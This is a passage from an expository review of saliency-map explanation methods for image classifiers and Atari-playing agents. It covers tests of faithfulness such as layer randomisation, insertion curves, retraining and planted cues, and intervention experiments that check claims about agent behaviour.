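Scores for pairs of features can miss interactions between three features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with three switches that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on. Knowing the state of two switches doesn't help predict the output. Some interaction methods give every pair a score of 0, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of +¼ or −¼. Neither set of scores shows that all three switches work together.

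Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much adding a feature reduces the model's error, first alone and then alongside different sets of other features. They use these reductions to give each feature three numbers. The smallest reduction is the feature's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the reduction it gives alone minus the smallest reduction, and its synergy is the largest reduction minus the one it gives alone. If a hidden object counts as absent, each object in the AND example has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0, and each object in the OR example has a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 1. Three heatmaps could display these numbers, but they wouldn't show which other regions a feature works with. Computing exact values again requires every combination of features, and sampling only some of them can make a feature's unique contribution look larger than it is.

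Another option is to show the combinations themselves. The graphs in *One Explanation is Not Enough* start from several sets of patches, each sufficient for the classification, and show how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are removed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which people predicted how an image classifier would respond when part of an image was covered. Heatmaps did not significantly change their accuracy compared with no explanation, whereas the graphs raised it from 57% to 86%. The test used images with several sufficient sets, where a single heatmap should be least helpful.

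### From one frame to many

Even a full account of how features interact in one frame doesn't show what the agent does in other frames. An agent might ignore the ball while it rises and track it while it falls. A map of a frame with a rising ball would then show the ball as dark, with no sign that it will become important when it falls a second later.

Researchers can combine many maps to look for patterns. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, do this for image classifiers. A second model divides each image into named segments, such as "eyes" or "mane", and the software averages the saliency in each segment:

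score of segment = |sum of saliency over its pixels| / number of pixels

It then ranks the segments in each image and averages their scores or ranks over many images. The names matter because the same object can appear in different places. Averaging the heatmaps pixel by pixel would spread a moving ball's saliency across the screen, whereas averaging by name combines it under "ball" wherever the ball appears. Beylier and colleagues use the same idea to compute totals for each object in Atari games.

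Hinns and Martens tested whether such tables reveal a classifier's reliance on incidental cues. They trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and added watermarks to some of the zebra photographs. When at least 15% of the zebra photographs had a watermark, the table clearly showed its influence. Accuracy was a less sensitive warning sign. Even when 25% had a watermark, the classifier's accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. A second test used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, in which the background often gave away the activity. The tables showed that classifiers relied heavily on rocks and water, and less so after training with more varied backgrounds.

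The table contains only segments that the second model can find and name. In the watermark test, Hinns and Martens already knew what to look for and included "watermark" in the list of segments. They also warn that one way of averaging, which ranks missing segments last, can hide features that matter in only a few images. Averaging also hides the difference between a ball that scores 0.1 in every frame and one that scores 1 in every tenth frame and 0 in the rest, although the second pattern suggests that the agent uses the ball only in particular situations.

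Averaging over frames doesn't recover the interactions either. If both objects are visible in a thousand frames, each object's average Shapley value is still 0.5 for both the AND and OR detectors. Frames with only one object would distinguish the detectors, because the OR detector responds to them and the AND detector doesn't, but a researcher would have to group the frames by which objects are visible before averaging. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps more of this information for image classifiers. It explains individual images in terms of object parts, matches the parts across images, and selects a small set of explanations that together cover many images.

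Agents add a further difficulty because their own actions determine which frames they see. If a Breakout agent always keeps its paddle close to the ball, a table built from its games will contain few frames in which the two are far apart. Video clips that summarise the agent's strategy will also contain few such frames if they come only from its normal play. To learn how the agent handles a distant ball, researchers would have to intervene in the game.

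## Do the maps reflect what the network computes?

A map that leaves out interactions and other frames could still correctly show how much each region influenced one output. Nobody has a correct map to check it against, and the impossibility theorems rule out guarantees for some methods. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests, most of them for image classifiers. Huber and colleagues adapted two to Atari agents.

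### Agreement with experts

One tempting test is to check whether the maps highlight the regions that experts consider relevant. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heatmaps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of signs of disease. Grad-CAM generally located the disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest below the benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

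These results don't show whether the maps were faithful. The heatmaps may have misrepresented the classifiers, or they may have shown correctly that the classifiers relied on something other than the disease. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A classifier trained on images from this centre and a general hospital could learn to rely on the stamp, because more of the centre's patients have cancer. A faithful map would then highlight the stamp and score badly against the radiologists' outlines. A close match with the outlines wouldn't establish faithfulness either, because a method that highlighted anything unusual in the lungs would match them whatever the classifier did.

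### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test saliency maps without knowing what the correct map is. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and redrew the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

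Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. A developer using guided backpropagation to look for faults would see much the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores stopped corresponding to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues displayed only the size of the scores, they could still make out the bird in the photograph after randomising several groups of layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image shows in the map even if the gradients are random.

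In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network had memorised its training images and could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced reasonable-looking maps for handwritten digits, because the shape of the digit was clearly visible.

Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues use a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters to explain the resemblance. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map even when the weights are random.

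A saliency method can fail the test because of the images. If a picture has only one prominent object, the method may produce maps that trace it for both a trained and a random network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so the method passed.

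Passing this test doesn't show that a map is faithful either, since a pattern of meaningless spots would pass if it changed with the weights. Grad-CAM passes, but in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) found that it highlights parts of an image that a classifier cannot use. They trained a classifier with certain weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows could not affect its output. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

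Taimeskhanov and colleagues then showed it images with one object in the usable part and another in the unusable strip. They scored each map by how much of its strength fell in the strip, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). Grad-CAM averaged about 22 on both image sets, a related method called EigenCAM averaged more than 50, and HiResCAM scored 0.

Grad-CAM fails this test because it gives each feature map a single weight. If a feature map responds to dogs' faces and supports the label in the upper part of the image, a dog's face in the strip that cannot affect the output gets the same positive weight. HiResCAM weights each cell separately, so cells that cannot affect the output get zero. A Grad-CAM map that is bright over the score display is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses the score.

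### The same check on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which outputs one Q-value per action, on each of Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. Huber and colleagues then tested occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME on 1,000 frames from each game, randomising each network layer by layer, starting at the output.

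Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. That layer turns internal features into Q-values, so it affects the choice of action most directly. A map that stays the same when this layer is randomized can show that a region affects the network, but not why the agent prefers moving left over moving right.

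To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference. The original formula adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. Replacing it with one that uses only the chosen action's output made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

If blurring the ball strongly disturbs the network's internal features, almost any output layer, trained or random, will produce large changes in some Q-values. The original formula includes all the Q-values, so the ball looks bright on the map whether or not that layer was trained. The change in a single Q-value depends much more on the particular weights leading to that value.

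Comparing maps can also mislead. LIME's maps for trained and random networks were very similar on a measure that compares edges, but not on the two other measures. LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels whatever the network has learned, so the superpixel boundaries appear in both maps. Huber and colleagues therefore doubt that the high similarity means LIME ignores the network's weights.

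They used the check only to identify methods that don't work at all. It cannot rank the methods that pass, so they also tested whether the highest-scoring pixels affected the agents' outputs.

### Removing and restoring pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. In the toy agent, the ball adds 3 to the score for "left", the paddle adds 1 and the score display adds 0. If a map ranks these features correctly, insertion raises the score for "left" from 0 to 3 and then to 4, where it stays when the score display is restored. With the reverse ranking, the score stays at 0 after the first step, then rises to 1 and 4. The correct ranking therefore gives a larger area under the curve.

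Deletion tests can mislead when the network's output depends on a combination of objects. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a network detects whether either of two objects is present, a deletion test wrongly treats whichever object it removes first as useless. The partly hidden images are also unlike those the network has seen, and some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the original. Huber and colleagues used only insertion tests, because deletion resembles the way perturbation methods make their maps and might favour those methods.

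Huber and colleagues restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and measured two outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the agent's situation is. To isolate the choice of action, they used an estimate of the advantage:

advantage of action a = Q(a) − average Q-value over all actions

If the Q-values are 5 for left and 4 for right, left has an advantage of 0.5 over their average. An object that raises both Q-values by 2 changes the agent's estimate of the situation's value but not this advantage.

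The first table gives the average area under the insertion curve for the Q-value, with hidden pixels painted black. Higher numbers are better. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing frames into superpixels for LIME, but the tables include only SLIC.

| Q-value | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 3.16 | 5.65 | 1.01 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 3.04 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
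| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 3.39 | 2.40 | 0.89 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 | 6.12 | 3.25 | 1.11 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 2.13 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The second gives the results for the advantage.

| Advantage | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
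| RISE | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Occlusion did best on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, while SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. The maps fit this pattern. In Ms. Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, though maps from the other methods often did. A player can tell a lot from the score about how well the game is going, but doesn't need it to choose a direction.

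The rankings changed when Huber and colleagues hid pixels with random noise instead of black. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 on the Q-value when pixels were hidden with black but 0.54 with noise, below the 0.85 of a random map. Occlusion with grey patches scored 0.32 with black and 2.98 with noise. When the test measured the advantage, random maps beat all the methods in the main comparison in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA did better in both games when it blurred regions instead of painting them black. RISE came closest to working under all conditions, but a method matched to the test usually did much better.

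Scores also varied widely between frames (occlusion's score of 3.08 had a standard deviation of 3.2), and each game had only one agent, so small differences in the tables mean little. Huber and colleagues also chose the methods' settings based on results from the same kind of insertion test. The large reversals are more informative and support their conclusion that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general. SARFA with black patches, for example, shows which visible objects mattered for the choice of action, because painting an object black in Ms. Pac-Man effectively deletes it.

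### Retraining, and inputs that can lose parts

One way to address the problem of unnatural images is to train the network on them. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than random scores on this test.

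In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue that ROAR underrates the methods because of how it treats negative scores. Part of a bird may be evidence for the label "kite" but stronger evidence for another species, which gives it a negative score for "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so this part stays in the image, and the retrained network can learn to recognise kites from it.

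Cai and colleagues scored pixels with integrated gradients, then removed 90% of each image in different ways and retrained networks on the rest. Networks retrained on the highest-scoring 10% of pixels were over 20% more accurate than those retrained on the lowest-scoring 10%, which are the pixels ROAR keeps. Keeping the pixels with scores closest to zero gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal. They therefore recommend keeping the highest-scoring pixels and checking how well the network can still learn. They also suggest retraining only the final layer, which can be about 100 times as fast.

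However, retraining creates a different network. Zhou and colleagues describe a network that uses only one of two equally good features. If the test removes that feature, the retrained network can switch to the other and be just as accurate, so a correct map appears wrong. Retraining an agent would complicate the test further, because the new agent would play differently and see different frames.

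Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, avoided retraining by choosing models that can handle missing parts of the input. Their models use microscope slides of tissue to predict, for example, whether a tumour is present or how long the patient will survive. The software cuts each slide into thousands of patches, and the models accept any number of them, so removing some leaves an ordinary, smaller input with no grey squares.

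They removed patches in steps of 1%, once starting with the highest-scoring patches and once starting with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. They repeated this for all 60 combinations of ten datasets, two ways of encoding patches and three model designs. The table gives the average ranks among six methods and a random baseline, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
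|---|---|
| Each patch shown to the model alone | 1.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Gradient times input, attention, squared gradient | 4.4 to 5.9 |

Attention maps are the most common in this field, but they were often hardly better than random ones. Relevance propagation worked best for transformers, and showing patches alone worked best for the other two model designs. Krebs and colleagues had found relevance propagation less faithful than occlusion for their prostate cancer classifier, so its good result here may not carry over to other networks.

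Plain gradients pass the randomisation check but rank near the bottom of this benchmark. These results are compatible because a score can depend on the network's weights and still poorly predict what happens when a patch is removed. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the effects of individual patches, not their interactions. None of their models chose actions, but the poor results for attention are a reason to test the attention maps of robots and game-playing agents before relying on them.

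### Planting a known cue

Researchers can also create a correct answer by forcing a network to use a particular cue. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict them. They then altered part of every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its colours. A network that labels new images almost perfectly must be relying on the alteration. They measured how much of the map fell in the altered region:

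share = sum of |score| inside the region / sum of |score| over the whole image

For a faithful map of such a network, the share should be close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and examined the 70 that were more than 95% accurate. None of the five saliency methods they tested came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would average 40%.

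The maps also showed little sign that the networks were coming to depend on the cue. The share should have risen with accuracy during training, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear rise. Methods often did worse when the cue was a missing watermark than when it was a visible one. A network can base its output on the absence of a watermark, and a faithful map should then highlight where the watermark would have been. Breakout poses a similar problem because a tunnel is an area with no bricks.

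The labels in this test must be random so that the original image content can't predict them. Earlier benchmarks added a cue without making the original content useless. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) used one such benchmark and reported that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore an added cue if something else in the image predicts the label equally well, in which case a map that doesn't highlight the cue would be correct.

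*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested 16 saliency methods on classifiers with trojans, which are hidden rules that make a classifier give a chosen wrong label whenever a trigger appears. The methods often failed to identify the triggers, even when applied to images that contained them. This is the easiest case, because a real investigator would not know which images to look at.

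Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on it, by training a network that has to use a known cue and checking that the method finds that cue. Huber and colleagues doubt that this test transfers easily to agents, because agents have no fixed set of labelled images to alter, and it isn't clear how an agent that plans for later rewards should respond to an artificial cue. A method's success with one cue is also weak evidence of how it will do with others, since the results in Zhou and colleagues' tests depended heavily on the type of alteration.

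### Watermarks that carry no information

A method that finds a planted watermark may do so only because watermarks stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with classifiers of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the label. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did. The classifiers trained on the first set relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

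The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. Whether an image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two sets, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted in a heatmap could not have told whether the classifier had learned to use it as a shortcut.

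Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect visible structure in the image rather than what the model has learned. The watermark results alone don't establish this, because a feature can affect the output without carrying information about the label. A classifier may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the image of the animal, and a watermark may disrupt the output of a classifier trained without any. A map that highlights the watermark would be faithful in both cases.

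Another experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They reversed the way the software stores brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained new classifiers. The pictures showed the same things, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Their maps therefore depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of how to store the image. The experiments used one standard network design and the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better.

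They note that Atari games have the same weakness as a test case, because the important objects often contrast sharply with a plain background. A Breakout map may highlight the ball just because it is bright against black.

### Is faithfulness the right goal?

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness "is not a productive goal" for saliency methods. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly accurate but useless to a reader, so any readable map has to leave things out. They compare a map to a classifier's test accuracy, which is a helpful summary even though it omits most of what the classifier does. They propose replacing a single overall standard with nine properties that users can trade off against each other, including speed, whether repeated runs give the same map, how many features are highlighted, and how the map responds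 to changes in the input or the model.

Boggust and colleagues discussed the trade-offs between saliency methods with three radiologists. Designers usually try to remove visual noise from heatmaps, but radiologists are used to noisy images and take the noise as a sign of uncertainty, so a clean map could make a finding look more certain than it is. The researchers suggest that plain gradients may suit radiologists better than LIME, which can give a different map each time it runs.

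Three interviews are little evidence for a choice of method, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' results on tissue slides give reason to doubt this choice. The disagreement with people who test for faithfulness is also smaller than it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation of a complex model is likely to be perfectly faithful, and two of the nine properties, sensitivity to the input and to the model, are parts of what others call faithfulness. Separating the properties is useful because Huber and colleagues found that a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

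Treating these properties as optional is more questionable. A user can reasonably trade detail for readability, but a map that would look the same for an untrained network cannot explain what a trained one has learned. Boggust and colleagues say that someone who mainly wants to compare inputs might choose guided backpropagation even though it is insensitive to the model. But an edge detector also responds to every change in the input, and nobody would use its output to explain a network's decision.

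## Do explanations read off the maps survive experiments?

A faithful map can still mislead, because someone has to interpret it. To test an interpretation, researchers have to work out what it predicts, then change the agent's training or the game and see whether the prediction holds.

### Agents that copied the answer

Greydanus and colleagues set up a test where they knew the right interpretation in advance. They took a strong "expert" agent for each of three games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added "hint pixels" at the top of every frame to show the expert's most likely move. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves, which these agents could do from the hints alone. They trained a control group the same way but gave its hint pixels random values, so it had to learn from the game itself.

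Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents' average scores matched or beat a human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, however, the hint pixels stood out in the blur maps of the agents that could copy, but not in those of the controls.

This is good evidence because the control group had hint pixels in the same place, so the maps can't have highlighted them just because they were conspicuous. The maps for Clark and colleagues' image classifiers failed a similar comparison, because they highlighted a watermark about equally whether or not it had been useful in training.

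It was also an easy case, because the hint pixels never moved and had only one possible use, so a viewer who saw them light up had little to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues knew where to look and judged the difference by eye. They don't report scrambling the hints after training, which would have measured how heavily the agents relied on them. Some agents may have used the game as well. Greydanus and colleagues noted that the map sometimes highlighted both the hints and the ball in the Breakout videos they later showed to 31 students.

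### Stories about strategy

In the same paper, Greydanus and colleagues also explain how strong agents play, this time without a control group. They made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted the strategies that stood out.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" describes a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From the play alone, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. After seeing the maps, which stayed dark over the approaching ball, they decided it had learned a precise series of moves. They could have tested this by making the opponent less predictable. An agent that replays a fixed series of moves should then start to miss, whereas one that tracks the ball in memory should adapt.

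"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" examined whether a Space Invaders agent was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or aiming at individual ones. It concluded that the agent was aiming, because the policy map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot it. Removing that alien as soon as it was highlighted would have been a good test. If the agent was aiming at it, the ship should change course.

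In Breakout, they expected promising places for a tunnel to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the value map showed fairly little saliency for 20 frames, then lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for the next 70. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the value map can change without the agent playing differently, so the paddle's movements before and after the switch would be better evidence of a new mode.

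In a fourth case, an untested reading was still useful. The maps suggested that some weak Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues looked at the rewards and found that an agent got a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check this without a saliency map. To show that the lack of a penalty was why the agents weren't tracking the ghosts, they would still have had to add one and retrain the agents.

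### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To find out how common such untested explanations were, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main kinds of saliency map for agents. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. The survey lists eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues as untested, including those about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

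Annasamy and Sycara had tested two of the three claims. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its route. They also turned a formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent failed because it kept shooting from the left as it had in training. The remaining claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues watched it play several more games and found that it usually suffocated.

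The survey counts claims, not papers, so the other papers may still have contained experiments. For example, it includes six untested claims by Mott and colleagues, who did test their attention maps by pasting a fish into Seaquest. One of the six, which the fish experiment didn't test, is that their Space Invaders agent sets "trip-wires" on either side of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one.

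Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper says that a Seaquest agent shot a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, but it is unclear what the agent would have done differently if it had understood. Another says that an agent in the driving game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when its map shifts from the cars to the counter showing how many are left to overtake. Atrey and colleagues suggest that people naturally sort what they see in a game into objects with causes and purposes, and assume that the agent does the same.

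### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent's play as a causal chain:

game state → pixels → network's outputs → action → next game state

The emulator draws each frame from the game state, its internal record of the game. A saliency method edits only the pixels, so the edited frame may match no possible game state, and the edit may not correspond to any change a player would recognise.

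Changing the game state avoids this problem, because the emulator draws the new frame in the usual way. Atrey and colleagues did so with ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays the same | stays the same | adding noise too faint for a person to see |
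| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays the same | mirroring the wall, tunnel included |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

A "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causality, alters more than the experimenter intended. Whether a change is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the wall is a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels, because the tunnel is still there, but it would be a poor test of whether the agent recognises damage to the left side of the wall, because the damage moves to the right.

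The chain of reasoning that Atrey and colleagues want researchers to write out beforehand has a standard form:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

Because a trained network's weights are fixed, this template lets us make a prediction. If something in the network represents a tunnel, it should also respond to a tunnel in a new place, and the saliency should move with the tunnel.

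Atrey and colleagues used the template to test three explanations, which they chose after watching many episodes with saliency maps. Their agents output a policy and a value estimate, like those of Greydanus and colleagues, but had no memory of earlier frames. They made gradient maps, blur maps and maps based on masking whole objects, and measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

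### The tunnel

The first claim was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it moves its paddle to send the ball there. Atrey and colleagues took a Breakout frame with a highly salient tunnel and mirrored the wall. This moved the tunnel to the other side, but the saliency pattern around it didn't reappear there. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern, so the relative positions of the three objects couldn't explain the original saliency either.

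They then slid the wall sideways in small steps. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in this frame, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The saliency still depended on where the tunnel was. They concluded that the tunnel's location had been confused with the tunnel itself.

This is enough to reject the claim that the agent responds to tunnels in general. The agent may still have learned about tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. An agent that always tunnels on the same side would have had little reason to learn about tunnels on the other side.

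The experiment also tested only part of the template. It measured whether the saliency followed the tunnel but didn't track where the agent sent the ball. An agent might keep sending the ball towards the moved tunnel even though the map had gone dim there. Testing this would have required letting the agent play on from the altered frame and recording where the ball hit the wall.

### The score

The other two claims concern Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the same moves always lead to the same situations, so an agent could use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide and so follows similar paths in each game.

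They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 equally often;
- fixing it at one number for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They recorded the first 1,000 time steps of play and averaged the results over 50 samples. The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score over time stayed nearly the same as in the unaltered game. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps and between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient maps.

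Atrey and colleagues report in their main text that only one of the four object-map correlations was statistically significant, but according to the p-values in their appendix, three were. The difference matters little here because, with so many time steps, even a very weak correlation can be significant.

The maps correctly highlighted the score, which did affect how the agent played. But they couldn't show what the agent used the score for, or that a false score would lead to its death. This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps. The network may be just as sensitive to a false score as to a true one, in which case a faithful map should look the same for both.

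### The enemies

On saliency maps of Amidar, enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. The proposed explanation was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided running into them. To test this, Atrey and colleagues measured the five enemies' saliency and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured their saliency again.

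The table gives the correlations for the blur maps. A negative number means that an enemy was brighter when it was closer.

| Enemy | Normal play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues treat even the correlations in normal play as negligible, and the pattern in their object maps was indeed inconsistent. In their blur maps, however, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were nearer during normal play, as the claim predicts. When the researchers set the distance themselves, only enemy 1 still showed a statistically significant effect, and it was weaker than before. Something else in normal play may therefore produce the pattern, such as the part of the maze where the agent tends to meet enemies. A viewer would have seen a real pattern and drawn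 the wrong conclusion about its cause.

Like the tunnel experiment, this one measured saliency, not behaviour. The agent may avoid nearby enemies well even if their saliency doesn't depend on distance.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool", good for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. They tested only three explanations, in two games and with one kind of agent, so their results don't show how often such explanations are wrong. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary and present their method as the main contribution. They also expect the method to work less well with repeated changes to the game if the agent has a memory, because the agent may remember what the game looked like before.

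### The map's fault or the reader's

Huber and colleagues object that when an explanation fails such a test, nobody can be sure whether the map misrepresented the agent or the person misread an accurate map. They also criticize the method for taking a lot of human effort, because people have to inspect the maps both to come up with an explanation and to test it.

The complaint about inspection is only partly fair. People chose the explanations by eye, but software measured the saliency in the two Amidar experiments. The objection about the cause of failure is harder to answer. Huber and colleagues found that blur maps depend only weakly on a network's output layer, so a blur map could easily mislead even a careful reader. Atrey and colleagues used three kinds of map, which makes a flaw in any single method a somewhat less likely cause. But all three methods alter or probe the pixels, so they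 could share the same weakness.

Recording the agent's behaviour as well as its saliency would better separate the two causes. For example, an experimenter could move the tunnel to the other side of the wall. If the agent sends the ball there but the map doesn't highlight the tunnel, the explanation was right and the map missed something. If the agent keeps sending the ball to the old place, the explanation was wrong, even if the map was faithful. Atrey and colleagues recorded behaviour only in the score experiment, as reward.

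Glanois and colleagues, whose survey of interpretable reinforcement learning appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2024, caution that a post-hoc explanation can seem to make sense and yet be "specious", citing Atrey and colleagues for the case of saliency maps. The survey contains no experiment of its own, so it adds no new evidence that the explanations fail. Glanois and colleagues organise the alternatives, such as policies written as decision trees or programs, and argue that people should be able to inspect a policy before anyone deploys it. They say that specious explanations aren't a problem when the readable policy itself makes the decisions, but acknowledge that most methods that directly learn a fully readable policy have worked only on toy problems.

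### Testing the readings during training

Beylier and colleagues cite Atrey and colleagues' finding that only 7% of claims had experimental support, and they tested their own claims. Their 2025 study tracks how much saliency each object receives as agents learn. In Breakout, the ball and paddle at first gained saliency and the bricks lost it in agents trained with each of four algorithms. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict future reward for each action, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a value estimate.

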